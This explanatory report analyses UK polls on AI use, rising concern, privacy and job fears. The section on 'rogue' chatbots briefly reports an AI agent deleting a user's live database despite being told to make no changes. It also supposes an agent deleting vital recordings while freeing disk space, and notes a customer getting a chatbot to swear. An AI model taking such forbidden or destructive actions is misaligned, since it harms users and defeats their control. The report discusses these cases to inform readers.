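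Some real users resemble those newcomers, so the number of users can grow a lot without much more enthusiasm for AI. In *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a survey by the Policy Institute at King's College London, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, yet more people agreed than disagreed that they would use AI. YouGov found that 60% of British workers who use AI in their jobs use it for "very little" of their work, and a quarter say they use it because their employer makes them.

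In Future's survey, however, the share of respondents who don't use chatbots at all rose from about 24% to 30%, unlike in the hypothetical example. If the survey covered the UK, this rise conflicts with the traffic data, which show the audience growing. The traffic data are more reliable on the number of users because they record visits and cover a known country.

Future's own results give little support to TechRadar's suggestion that more and more people are turning against the idea of AI or finding it useless. The share of respondents who were philosophically opposed to AI fell from about 13% to 10%, and the share who doubted that it could help them fell from about 18% to 14%. But Future added some new answers to the list this year, including a preference for human contact, and some respondents may have chosen these instead of the old ones.

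The non-users in DSIT's survey seem more indifferent than hostile. Of those who answered online, 44% said they preferred to do things without AI, 33% worried about privacy or security, 32% felt they didn't know enough about AI to use it, and 31% worried about accuracy. Preferring to do things without AI ranked above privacy, while the order was reversed among the people in Deltapoll's survey who limit their use. The 32% figure suggests that a lack of knowledge keeps more people from starting to use AI than King's acknowledged in its press release.

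No good UK figure on heavy use can be compared with Future's. DSIT estimates that about 21% of adults use generative AI daily, and Verian also puts daily use of AI tools at 21%. DSIT's figure comes from the first year of its survey and Verian's is a single reading, so neither shows a trend, and the heaviest users may well have cut back.

### Do people hold back in sensitive matters?

Many people in the UK use AI for help with their health, even though privacy was the most common reason for limiting AI use in Deltapoll's survey. In the King's healthcare poll of March 2026, 15% of UK adults had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, according to King's Health Partners (2026), a partnership between the university and London hospitals. One in ten had used AI for therapy or wellbeing support instead of seeing a trained professional.

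The most common reasons for asking a chatbot about health were convenience (46%), curiosity (45%) and not knowing whether the problem was serious enough for a GP (39%). A quarter had been waiting too long for NHS services. People who use a chatbot because they can't get an appointment may have strong reservations about it but still count as users. The phrase "instead of" may also overstate how many GP visits chatbots replaced, because some people with a minor complaint would otherwise have done nothing.

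Of those who had sought health advice from AI, 21% decided against seeing a professional because of something a chatbot told them. If this is a share of the 15%, it comes to about 3% of all adults. Most people who used AI for health advice were happy with it, and 59% said it had been good for their physical health.

Estimates of emotional use vary even more than estimates of use in general. DSIT found that 10% of generative AI users, or about 6% of adults, had used it for support with emotional or relationship issues in the past three months. In the King's poll, 10% of adults had used AI in place of a professional. That figure should be the lower of the two, because people who replace a therapist are only some of those who seek emotional support from AI. It may be higher because the King's question had no three-month limit and included "wellbeing", which could mean advice on sleep or exercise.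 The poll's online sample may also have been keener on AI.

At the high end, Enock and Margetts found that 31% of people who use chatbots weekly use them for personal and emotional support at least occasionally. Their question listed help with important decisions as an example of such support, though a person choosing between two job offers would probably not call that an emotional issue.

Estimates for legal and financial questions vary similarly. DSIT found that 16% of users, or about 9% of adults, had asked AI about these topics, while Verian found 21% for legal, financial or personal advice. Far more of DSIT's users, 58%, had written or edited documents with AI. Some people who trust AI with a cover letter must be choosing not to tell it about their debts. But most people write something every week and few need a lawyer, so DSIT's figures can't show how many had a legal or financial problem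 and chose not to ask AI about it.

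## Has concern about AI grown since 2023?

Concern about AI in the UK has almost certainly grown since 2023, and most of the growth seems to have come after the summer of 2024. In King's College London's figures, the share of UK adults who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because chance could just about explain a change that small. But the ONS measured a rise about three times as large, and other pollsters have found falling enthusiasm.

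In the King's figures, the share of adults who see more benefits than risks fell from 38% to 34%. The share who gave neither of the two main answers stayed at 14%.

### The October 2023 survey

King's marks October 2023 with an asterisk in its press release but doesn't name the earlier survey in that sentence. The baseline is almost certainly the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which Deltapoll ran for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body. The survey covered nine countries, and Deltapoll interviewed 1,090 UK adults online between 9 and 13 October 2023. The firm and the month match, and the question seems to match too, since the Centre reports views on whether the potential risks of AI outweigh the potential benefits. In the UK, the largest group thought AI had more risks. The Centre's summary gives no UK percentage for this question, so the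 link to the 48% is an inference.

Both institutions paraphrase the question, so the match could conceal a small difference in wording. If Deltapoll asked about "potential" risks in 2023 and "risks" in 2026, people in the earlier survey may have counted dangers that AI did not yet pose. The answer options were probably the same, though, since 14% of people fell outside the two main answers both times.

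Much of the 2023 survey, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wanted for the AI Safety Summit, was about danger. Deltapoll asked which uses of AI people found most useful, such as diagnosing illness, but also about cyberattacks, biological weapons, humans losing control of AI and the risk of extinction. If the questions about danger came first, people may have been thinking about catastrophe when they weighed risks against benefits. The 48% could then be too high for a fair comparison, in which case concern would have grown by more than 4 points. The 2026 survey could have had a similar problem if Deltapoll asked why people limit their use of AI before it asked about risks.

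News about the summit could also have raised the 48%. Deltapoll's interviews took place about three weeks before the government held the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 (ONS, 2023). But this effect was probably small. When the ONS first asked its own question about risks and benefits, in the month of the summit, 26% saw more risks than benefits. Nine months later, the figure was 25%.

### Could chance explain the rise?

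Two random samples will usually give slightly different results even if nobody has changed their mind. To find out how different, a statistician adds the variances of the two percentages and takes the square root, which gives the standard error of the difference:

standard error = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂ )

For the share who see more risks than benefits, the steps are:

- In 2023, 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,090 ≈ 0.000229.
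- In 2026, 0.52 × 0.48 / 2,055 ≈ 0.000121.
- The sum is 0.000350, and its square root is 0.0187, or about 1.9 percentage points.

Dividing the 4-point rise by this standard error gives a *z*-score of about 2.1. If opinion had not changed, about 3 in 100 pairs of samples would differ by at least this much in either direction. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if that number is below 5, which corresponds to a *z*-score above 1.96, so the rise narrowly qualifies. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.87, or about 0.3 to 7.7 points.

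Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from the smaller 2023 sample. Even if Deltapoll had interviewed every adult in the country in 2026, the standard error would still have been 1.5 points.

The calculation so far ignores weighting, which increases the variance by a factor called the *design effect*. A design effect of 1.3, which is modest for a poll that weights on several traits, would make the 2,055 answers only as precise as about 1,580 equally weighted ones, and the 1,090 as precise as about 840.

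| | No loss from weighting | Design effect of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the rise | 1.9 points | 2.1 points |
| *z*-score | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Probability of so large a difference if opinion had not changed | 3% | 6% |
| 95% interval | 0.3 to 7.7 points | −0.2 to 8.2 points |

With that design effect, the rise is no longer statistically significant, and the same is true for any design effect above about 1.2. Rounding also makes the size of the rise uncertain. A reported change from 48% to 52% could be a rise of 3.2 points (48.4% to 51.6%) or 4.8 points (47.6% to 52.4%).

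The fall in "more benefits" from 38% to 34% adds less evidence than it seems to. The other answers stayed at 14%, so any rise in "more risks" had to come with an equal fall in "more benefits". Testing the lead of "more risks" over "more benefits" uses both figures. The lead grew from 10 points to 18, and this change has a larger standard error, about 3.4 points, because each person who switches sides raises one figure and lowers the other. The *z*-score is 2.3, or 2.0 with a design effect of 1.3. This is slightly better evidence of a change, but still not enough to rely on without other surveys.

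The best estimate is a rise of 4 points, and even the wider interval lies almost entirely above zero, so a result just below the threshold wouldn't show that opinion had stayed the same.

### What other surveys found

The best check is an ONS survey from June 2026, the same month as Deltapoll's. In it, 38% of adults in Great Britain thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024. The ONS drew its sample at random from people who had completed earlier official surveys, and 3,510 adults answered.

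Chance cannot explain a 13-point rise in samples of this kind. Even if only 1,000 people had answered in 2024 and weighting had halved the effective size of both samples, the rise would be nearly six standard errors. The ONS did change the definition of AI that it showed people beforehand, adding self-driving vehicles to the list of examples after August 2024. These may alarm some people more than Alexa does, but one extra example is unlikely to have moved opinion by 13 points.

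The ONS figure of 38% is lower than Deltapoll's 52% mostly because of the answer options. The ONS let people answer that the risks and benefits are equal, and 43% did. Deltapoll probably had no such option, or at least not a prominent one, since only 14% of its respondents chose neither risks nor benefits. Among people who took a side, ONS respondents were more negative, choosing risks over benefits by nearly three to one, compared with about three to two in Deltapoll's survey.

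*More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports responses to a differently worded question. In April 2026, 41% of 2,000 people in the UK agreed that AI has more disadvantages than advantages, 33% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 19% disagreed. Three polls within three months therefore put the worried share at 52%, 38% and 41%. Deltapoll's 52% is 14 and 11 points above the other two figures, and both gaps are far larger than the whole rise that King's reported, so only a repeated question can measure a trend. Comparing the ONS figure for 2023 with Deltapoll's for 2026, for example, would make concern appear to have doubled, from 26% to 52%.

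The choice of answers may also explain why the rise was so much larger in the ONS survey. Deltapoll offered no middle option, so someone who leaned slightly towards thinking AI risky in 2023 would have been counted among its 48%, while the ONS would have counted them among those who saw equal risks and benefits. If that person had become seriously worried by 2026, the ONS would have one more person who sees more risks, but Deltapoll's figure would be unchanged. If many people changed in this way, the growth in concern came more from slightly worried people becoming more worried than from others starting to worry.

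The ONS also found that fewer people are neutral about whether AI will benefit them personally. Between November 2023 and June 2026, the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 27%. The share who agreed hardly changed, going from 38% to 36%. Either most people who expected to benefit still do, or others have replaced those who changed their minds.

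Ipsos (2026) released early British results from its Global Trends survey in September. 35% thought AI was having a positive impact on the world, down 7 points since 2025, while 49% disagreed, up 8. If each year's sample had about 1,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce changes that large. Ipsos also asked about technology in general, and 62% agreed with the statement "I fear that technological progress is destroying our lives." That was 7 points more than in 2025 and the highest share since Ipsos first asked in 1997. People tend to agree with statements in polls, so 62% may overstate the fear, but that tendency should affect every year about equally.

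In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), the share of Britons who thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. That is twice the fall Deltapoll found in its "more benefits" answer over the same period. The share who said such products excited them fell by 8 points in the last year, to 29%.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also found growing concern. It came out in September 2026 after a week of warnings about the technology, so part of the increase may have been a reaction to the news. In December 2025, 75% told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but a single figure doesn't show that concern has grown.

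The table lists the questions that pollsters have asked more than once. Where a survey has more than two results for a question, the table gives the earliest and latest comparable ones.

| Survey | Answer | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deltapoll | AI has more risks than benefits | 48% (October 2023) | 52% (June 2026) | +4 |
| Deltapoll | AI has more benefits than risks | 38% (October 2023) | 34% (June 2026) | −4 |
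| ONS | AI has more risks than benefits | 26% (November 2023) | 38% (June 2026) | +12 |
| ONS | Disagree that AI will benefit them | 14% (November 2023) | 27% (June 2026) | +13 |
| ONS | Agree that AI will benefit them | 38% (November 2023) | 36% (June 2026) | −2 |
| Ipsos, AI Monitor | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 46% (2023) | 38% (2026) | −8 |
| Ipsos, Global Trends | AI is having a positive impact on the world | 42% (2025) | 35% (2026) | −7 |

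### The government's tracker

The government also surveys attitudes to AI, but it changed how it reported the answers, so the main figures from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Respondents score AI's impact on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). In August 2023, 25% gave a score from 0 to 3, up from 20% in the summer of 2022, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI*. Another 14% gave a score from 8 to 10, which the Centre counted as positive.

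A year later, the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* reported that 43% expected a positive impact and 33% a negative one. These figures aren't comparable with the previous report's because the government had changed the bands. It now counted scores of 6 and 7 as positive instead of neutral, and a score of 4 as negative, so the tripling of the positive share doesn't show that optimism tripled.

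The tracker also asks for one word that describes how people feel about AI, and the bands don't affect those answers. Dividing the published counts by the number of usable replies gives a rough trend:

| Word | Summer 2022 | August 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scary" | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| "Worried" or "worry" | 5% | 7% | 9% |

Fear grew a little between 2023 and 2024 on this measure, but so did approval. The word "good" rose from under 2% of replies to nearly 4%. These shares are small, and the researchers may have grouped similar words differently each year.

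Some of the tracker's other results show no growth in pessimism. The share of people who expected AI to have a positive impact on healthcare was 51% in 2023 and 52% in 2024, and for education it rose from 39% to 41%. Roar News reports that "nervous" was the most common feeling about AI in the King's survey in both 2023 and 2026, though the share of people who felt nervous may still have risen.

### When did opinion change?

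Deltapoll's two surveys were 32 months apart, so they can't show how concern changed in between. The share who see more risks could have climbed by about 1.5 points a year, or stayed at 48% and then jumped in spring 2026. It could also have peaked at 57% in 2025 and still been falling when King's announced the increase.

Judging by the other surveys, concern most likely rose late in the period. In the ONS series, the share who see more risks was flat from November 2023 to August 2024, then rose by 13 points in less than two years. The share who disagreed that AI will benefit them rose by 6 points in the 21 months to August 2025 and by another 7 in the next ten months. Ipsos also found large changes between 2025 and 2026. Devlin and colleagues write that attitudes have become more negative "over the past three years", which is true of the start and end points but could suggest a steady decline.

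Concern was already growing before October 2023. The tracker's 5-point rise in negative scores came between summer 2022 and August 2023, when chatbots became widely known. So the King's baseline does not reflect opinion before ChatGPT, and a baseline from 2022 might well have shown a larger increase.

The reason for the change in opinion is less clear. Ipsos suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype, and only 35% of Britons in its survey said AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years. Disappointment would explain why excitement fell, but it fits less well with the ONS results, in which the share of people who expect AI to benefit them barely fell. The clearer change in the ONS results is that undecided people became negative. Part of the trend may also have little to do with AI in particular, because Ipsos found that the fear that technology is destroying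 our lives has doubled in Britain since 2013.

### Does it make sense to ask about "AI" in general?

A person may reasonably want AI to look for tumours but not to decide who gets a loan. A question about AI in general doesn't distinguish between such uses, so the answers may depend on which use respondents think of first.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute designed their surveys to avoid the problem. Before their first survey, in 2022/23, researchers had mostly asked about AI or automation in general, or about a few familiar examples such as self-driving cars, according to a presentation by the Ada Lovelace Institute. Some surveys made people choose between opposites such as "helpful" and "harmful". The two institutes instead asked a random sample in Great Britain about 17 specific uses. Their second survey, which NatCen ran across the UK in October and November 2024,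 included large language models and software that predicts cancer or loan repayment.

For each use, the institutes asked people whether they had heard of it, how beneficial they thought it was and how much it concerned them. Because benefit and concern were separate questions, someone could give a high score to both. On the risk-benefit question, that person would have to choose one side or be among the 14% who gave some other answer.

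An experiment in the government's tracker tested how much people's views of AI depend on what it is used for. In August 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation showed each person five pairs of imaginary AI systems and asked which system in each pair they preferred. The systems varied in what they did, in their advantage over other methods (such as greater accuracy), and in the risk they carried. For half the sample, the descriptions also included a safeguard against the risk. From thousands of these choices, the researchers could estimate how much each feature influenced people.

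| Feature of the AI system | Influence on choices, without safeguards | Influence on choices, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | 61% | 64% |
| The risk it carries | 24% | 24% |
| Its advantage over other methods | 15% | 13% |

People liked systems that detect cancer from an X-ray or identify households that need help with energy bills, and disliked systems that mark homework or assess whether someone will fail to repay a loan. The 61% partly reflects the researchers' choice of such different examples. If all the uses had been medical, the use would have mattered less and the risks more. The researchers also suspected that telling people a cancer detector is accurate has little effect because they already make their own assumptions about its benefits.

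Other surveys found similar differences. In the ONS survey, 27% would trust AI with customer service but only 4% with decisions in government. In the Tony Blair Institute's polling, 40% were comfortable with AI that personalises staff training, while 56% were uncomfortable with AI that monitors employees' performance. Those two figures measure opposite answers, so they can't be compared directly, but they show that a person's view of AI at work depends on how the employer uses it.

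For a trend, the bigger worry is that "AI" may have changed its meaning. In the tracker's one-word question, "robot" fell from 228 mentions in 2022 to 103 in 2024, while chatbots were becoming familiar. Suppose that 30% of people who have medical scans in mind see more risks than benefits, compared with 70% of people who have chatbots in mind. If 55% of the public think of scans and 45% of chatbots, the overall figure is 48%. If those shares swap, it is 52%. The whole rise in the King's figures would then have happened without anyone changing their opinion of scans or chatbots. (These numbers are invented, except for the 48% and 52%.)

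The ONS results make this unlikely to be the full explanation. The ONS definition included chatbots, medical tools and facial recognition as examples throughout, which should limit changes in what people take "AI" to mean. Yet the ONS found a larger rise than Deltapoll did.

The general question also has advantages. A list of specific uses goes out of date, so tracking attitudes to 17 uses from 2022 would miss whatever people started to worry about in 2026. An average across a list depends on which uses the researchers choose, and would look more favourable with five medical uses than with one. A general question lets people decide which uses matter most. Governments and companies also need to know the general mood, because someone who distrusts AI as a whole may refuse a good tool just for being labelled AI.

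Questions about AI in general and questions about specific uses are best used together. If views of specific uses stayed the same while views of AI in general got worse, people might be thinking of different uses, or of something the list left out, such as the companies behind AI. The tracker's stable figures for healthcare and education can't show whether this has happened, because they come from 2023 and 2024, before most of the rise in concern.

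### AI, wind turbines and the NHS

King's also reported that 29% of Deltapoll's respondents felt positive about AI, compared with 51% for wind turbines and 63% for the NHS. Deltapoll had asked them to rate their feelings about a list of public figures, places and groups.

These comparisons avoid some of the problems with comparing different polls, because the same people rated all three in the same few days. If Deltapoll reached an unusually gloomy sample, all three ratings should be lower. Wind turbines are also a technology that people argue about, so the 22-point gap between turbines and AI suggests that AI's low rating does not simply reflect a dislike of technology.

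The NHS is a less useful comparison because it is a public service that most people have relied on all their lives. Its rating also shows that a single percentage can mean little on its own. In the UK government's 2024 survey, 85% trusted the NHS to act in their best interest, 22 points more than were positive about it in Deltapoll's survey. In June 2026, 78% of ONS respondents named the NHS as an important issue facing the country, so people can evidently be fond of something and worried about it at the same time.

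In the King's survey, 34% thought AI had more benefits than risks, but only 29% felt positive about it, so some people saw its value without liking it. The other 71% may not all dislike AI, because they include anyone who felt neutral or had no opinion. The press release doesn't give a figure for that group.

AI looks unpopular next to the NHS, but it might look better next to social media companies, which only 33% trusted in the government's survey. The press release has no ratings from 2023, so the 29% can't show whether AI has become less popular. If King's repeats the list, the rating for wind turbines could serve as a control. A fall in both ratings would suggest that people were turning against technology more widely, while a fall for AI alone would be better evidence that they were turning against AI in particular.

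## What are people in the UK worried about?

Most people in the UK worry about AI's effect on their privacy and the country's jobs, and three-quarters are concerned that it could one day threaten humanity. Far fewer workers fear for their own job. Of the three fears in dpa's news story (privacy violations, job losses and "rogue" chatbots), only privacy is clearly linked to people limiting their use of AI.

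In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics asked people how AI could harm their lives. The most common worry was difficulty in telling whether news or information is fake (81%), followed by the use of personal data without consent (77%) and a greater chance of experiencing cybercrime (63%). Only 7% thought AI could not affect them negatively.

### How worried are people about privacy?

The 77% and the 63% measure different fears. Someone may trust a company to protect their account from cybercriminals but still worry that it will use their data without consent, for example by training its AI on their messages.

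Most people don't seem to trust companies on security either. In 2026, Ipsos found that only 37% of Britons trust that companies using AI will protect their data. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 UK consumers by the consultancy EY, 73% were concerned about AI systems being hacked or breached. In the same survey, 74% had used AI in the past six months, so at least 47% had both used it and were concerned about hacking or breaches.

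Some of this concern is probably about how businesses handle data in general, not AI specifically. In Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*, 71% were worried about how businesses collect and use data about them, and 69% about how businesses use AI in ways that affect them as consumers. Many of these people would presumably still worry about their data if businesses didn't use AI.

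### What happens to text typed into a chatbot?

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to improve a letter to her landlord. The letter gives her name and address and mentions that damp has made her asthma worse. Her phone sends the text to the chatbot company's computers, where the model produces a reply.

The company normally stores the conversation so she can return to it. If she deletes it, it disappears from her screen, but the company may keep a copy for a while for security or legal reasons. Automated checks look for misuse, and employees or contractors may read some conversations, including ones the checks flag by mistake.

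The company may also use her letter to train later models. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model so that it predicts text better. Researchers have got language models to reproduce names, phone numbers and addresses from their training text, even though the models don't keep that text as files. The risk for a single letter is small, since models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times.

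ChatGPT and Claude both have a setting that stops the company from training on new conversations in a personal account. The setting does not stop the company from storing them, so they could still leak. In March 2023, for example, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

UK data protection law lets the tenant ask the company for a copy of her personal data and, in many cases, ask it to delete that data. A company can easily delete a stored letter, but removing the letter's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

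It is unclear how often any of this harms people. Roar News argues that security concerns are "not unfounded" because users are advised not to give chatbots private information. The advice is sensible, but it shows only that there is a risk, not how large it is. Harm is also hard to trace. The tenant would have little chance of finding out whether a fraudster had got her address from a chatbot, an online shop or an old phone book.

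Using AI less protects people from only some of these risks. The tenant can avoid mentioning her asthma, or write the letter herself. But she can't stop her landlord from pasting her reply into a chatbot, and a company may already have trained a model on something she posted online ten years ago. So many of the 77% who worry about their data may see little point in using AI less.

### How worried are people about jobs?

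The fullest evidence comes from the survey on AI and work by the Policy Institute at King's College London and the university's Institute for AI, which is separate from the Deltapoll survey. The polling firm Opinium questioned four groups between 16 and 29 April 2026:

- 2,000 members of the UK public aged 16 or over, of whom 1,215 were workers
- 1,002 people in Great Britain aged 16 to 29
- 1,000 university students in Great Britain
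- 506 senior decision-makers in UK businesses with at least 11 employees

| View | Public | Aged 16–29 | Students | Workers | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI | 69% | 69% | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment | 57% | 56% | 55% | 54% | 37% |
| AI will create as many or more jobs than it eliminates | 17% | 22% | 33% | 21% | 49% |
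| Widespread job losses from AI would be worse than a normal recession | 50% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 39% |
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 28% | 34% | 23% | 10% |
| AI is likely to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years | 56% | 57% | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| The economic benefits will mainly go to wealthy investors and large companies | 65% | 55% | 57% | 64% | 58% |

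The groups are about equally worried about the economy, but their predictions differ. Employers are almost three times as likely as the public to think AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. Yet 59% of employers expect half of entry-level office jobs to disappear within five years, a slightly higher share than among the public. Some employers may expect new jobs to replace the old ones but go to different people.

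The students look more pessimistic than the public on some questions and more optimistic on others, partly because they have more definite opinions. When asked whether AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, 26% of the public and 12% of students answered "don't know". Among those who chose a side, 77% of the public and about 62% of students expected widespread unemployment.

The 57% may overstate how many people expect mass unemployment. Respondents chose between AI eliminating "far more" jobs than it creates and AI creating at least as many as it eliminates. Neither answer fits a person who expects a small net loss, and that person may have chosen "far more" as the closer one.

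The question on entry-level jobs was based on a prediction that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made in May 2025. According to the Policy Institute, he has since suggested that jobs will change to adapt. Respondents also considered a more hopeful forecast, based on a World Economic Forum report, in which AI eliminates 90 million jobs worldwide but creates nearly twice as many. Only 25% of the public thought this likely. Their doubts may be reasonable, because the Forum's figures include changes in work from many causes besides AI, such as ageing populations and the shift to clean energy.

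Asked which workers are most at risk from AI, 38% of the public named junior staff in professional roles, and only 5% named skilled manual workers such as plumbers. Almost half (46%) thought AI would replace computer programmers or reduce their number, and 44% thought the same of graphic designers.

### Why are workers less worried about their own jobs?

Among workers, 69% worry about the economic impact of job losses, while 38% worry that AI will replace their own job, including 16% who are very worried. These answers are consistent, because if AI eliminated one job in ten and nothing replaced them, unemployment would rise sharply even though nine in ten workers would keep their jobs.

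Almost half of workers (48%) said AI could do very little or none of their day-to-day work to their own standard. Graduates rated AI's abilities more highly and were also more worried about being replaced (45%, against 34% of non-graduates). This suggests that workers' worry depends partly on what they think AI can do.

Overconfidence may also explain some of the gap, because most people can't be right that AI is mainly harming other people's thinking. When the researchers asked whether AI tools are making people worse at thinking for themselves, 60% said yes. Only 27% of a similar group said it was happening to them. Excluding those who don't use AI tools raises the second figure to about 33%, still little more than half the first.

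Likewise, more employers worry about the economic effects of job losses (63%) than about AI replacing jobs in their own organisation (45%). Among employers, 26% expect AI to replace more than a quarter of their own entry-level roles over the next three years, while 44% of the public expect losses on that scale in entry-level roles generally.

Some people with secure jobs worry about their families instead. Half of parents with children under 30 were worried about how AI might affect their children's careers, and only 15% were excited.

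Other surveys give different figures for personal job worries, mostly because they asked about different things:

| Survey | Who answered | Worry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Institute | Workers | AI replacing their own job | 38% |
| Trades Union Congress | Working adults | AI's impact on their employment | 51% |
| ONS | All adults | AI could put their job at risk | About one in three |

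The highest figure, 51%, comes from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents British unions. The Independent's *Nearly two-thirds of young adults fear AI will take their jobs* explains that this figure includes people who fear that AI will change their job beyond recognition. A translator who expects to spend her days correcting machine translations might fear this without expecting to lose her job.

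The ONS figure is low because it includes pensioners. Nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk, compared with 4% of those aged 70 or over. Adults under 50 therefore seem more worried than the workers in the Policy Institute survey, but the ONS asked only whether this *could* happen, and people may accept that it is possible without worrying about it much.

### How many employers have cut jobs because of AI?

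In the Policy Institute survey, 22% of employers who use AI (101 of 460) said they had made roles redundant or reduced hiring specifically because of it. King's College London's summary described the 22% as a share of all employers, but including the 46 that don't use AI lowers the share to 20%.

| Size of business | Number using AI | Made redundancies or reduced hiring because of AI |
|---|---|---|
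| 11–49 employees | 88 | 9% |
| 50–249 employees | 194 | 24% |
| 250–999 employees | 94 | 29% |
| 1,000 or more employees | 84 | 23% |

According to the summary, the share rises with the size of the organisation. The smallest businesses stand out, but the difference between 29% and 23% is well within the margin of error, about 9 points for each of the two largest groups.

Small businesses are also heavily underrepresented. They make up about a fifth of the sample, although most UK businesses with more than ten employees are small. If 80 in every 100 such businesses were small, 16 medium-sized and four larger, the table's percentages would give an overall figure of about 12%. For workers, however, the higher figure may be the better guide, because large businesses each employ far more people.

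The 22% includes both employers that dismissed staff and employers that hired fewer people. A law firm that dismisses ten paralegals and one that takes on four trainees instead of five would both answer yes. The survey didn't ask how many jobs were involved, so the percentage can't be converted into a number of lost jobs.

Reduced hiring seems to account for much of the 22%. In *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, the Work Foundation, a research group at Lancaster University, found that 12% of employers had made redundancies in the past year for any reason. The two surveys may cover different kinds of employer, and the Policy Institute's question had no time limit, but it would be surprising if redundancies because of AI were much more common than redundancies overall.

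Of the 101 employers, 33% said the cuts had improved efficiency without significant downsides. Another 32% said the cuts had improved efficiency but caused problems such as skills gaps or low morale, and 12% said the cuts had created more problems than they solved.

More job cuts may follow. Half of all employers said they would see redundancies as a straightforward business decision or a positive step if AI meant they needed fewer staff. Only 17% said they would find the decision very difficult and try to avoid redundancies.

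### Does the job market support these fears?

Entry-level jobs have become harder to find, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The Policy Institute cites the job search site Adzuna, which reported in June 2025 that entry-level vacancies had fallen by 32% since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Another site, Indeed, reported a 33% fall in advertised graduate jobs in one year.

Measuring changes in job vacancies from the launch of ChatGPT can be misleading. UK employers were advertising unusually many jobs in 2022 as the economy recovered from the pandemic, so vacancies would probably have fallen anyway. Employment costs have also risen since then.

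One way to separate AI from the wider economy is to compare jobs that AI could affect a lot with jobs that it could affect only a little. Suppose adverts fell by 30% in the first group and 15% in the second. The weak economy might explain the 15% fall common to both, leaving AI as a possible cause of the other 15 points. (These numbers are invented.)

The Policy Institute summarises a 2025 study in which Bouke Klein Teeselink, a lecturer at King's, found that firms and occupations more exposed to AI had reduced hiring since 2022, mostly in junior positions. New openings fell most for software engineers, data analysts and IT specialists.

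This is better evidence than the overall fall in vacancies, but it isn't conclusive. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so they might have cut back on junior programmers even without AI. A 2026 UK government review judged that the evidence pointed to AI as a contributor to the fall in vacancies, but that it was too early to establish the cause.

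The public is similarly cautious about AI's current effect on jobs. When told that entry-level vacancies had fallen by about a third since 2022, only 10% picked AI as the main cause. Rising employment costs (20%) and a weak economy (16%) were more common answers, and 31% chose a combination of causes. People's fears seem to be mainly about the future. While 32% think AI's main effect on jobs so far has been to replace workers, 47% expect this to be its main effect in five years.

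The public also guessed that 35% of UK workers are in jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, half the International Monetary Fund's estimate of 70%. The 70% includes workers whom AI might only help, such as an accountant who finishes earlier because software checks her invoices, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people should be twice as worried.

Worry about AI has grown alongside worry about work in general. In June 2026, 54% of ONS respondents named employment as an important issue facing the UK, up from 31% two years earlier. People who already fear unemployment may find it easier to believe that AI will cause it.

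### What is a "rogue" chatbot?

The phrase can refer to a chatbot that gives harmful answers, such as abuse or dangerous medical advice. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD switched off part of its customer-service chatbot after a customer got it to swear and criticise the company. The incident embarrassed DPD but did little harm.

An *AI agent* can do more damage than an AI that only answers questions, because it also takes actions, such as sending emails or changing files. It may do something its user didn't ask for, or even something the user prohibited. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted an entrepreneur's live database, although he had told it not to make any changes.

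An agent can cause this kind of trouble without hostile intentions. Suppose an office manager tells it to free up space on a shared drive. The quickest way is to delete the largest files, which are the only recordings of a disciplinary hearing. She didn't mention the recordings because any colleague would have known to leave them alone.

Everyday errors are much more common than dramatic failures. In the Policy Institute survey, 65% of workers who use AI for work had found problems in its output, including 30% who had found factual errors and 18% who had found made-up sources, quotes or statistics. Most of those who described the consequences reported a minor inconvenience or no real problem, but 7% said the problem was serious. Among workers who use AI, only 44% usually or always check its output, so others may have missed errors.

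Poll questions on loss of control are mostly about threats much larger than a faulty chatbot. In YouGov's December 2025 survey of 1,287 UK adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. The question didn't specify how the threat would arise, so one respondent might have imagined a machine that nobody can switch off, and another a terrorist using AI to design a weapon. In the second case, the AI would be doing what its user wanted.

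In the same poll, 72% said they would not let AI act for them without their approval. This relates more directly to the problem with agents, since approving each step would have given the office manager a chance to save her recordings. It would also take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

In Verian's December 2025 survey, 75% of respondents were concerned about people using AI irresponsibly, and 74% about its use to spread misinformation. These are concerns about human misuse, such as faking a politician's voice with an AI system that follows instructions, so the results are weak evidence about whether people fear rogue AI.

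YouGov has also published interviews in which people told an AI interviewer what they wanted AI companies to know. Participants raised worries about trust, control and misuse, and also praised AI's help with everyday work. Because they had chosen to talk to an AI interviewer, people who strongly object to AI were probably less likely to take part.

### Which fear is the strongest?

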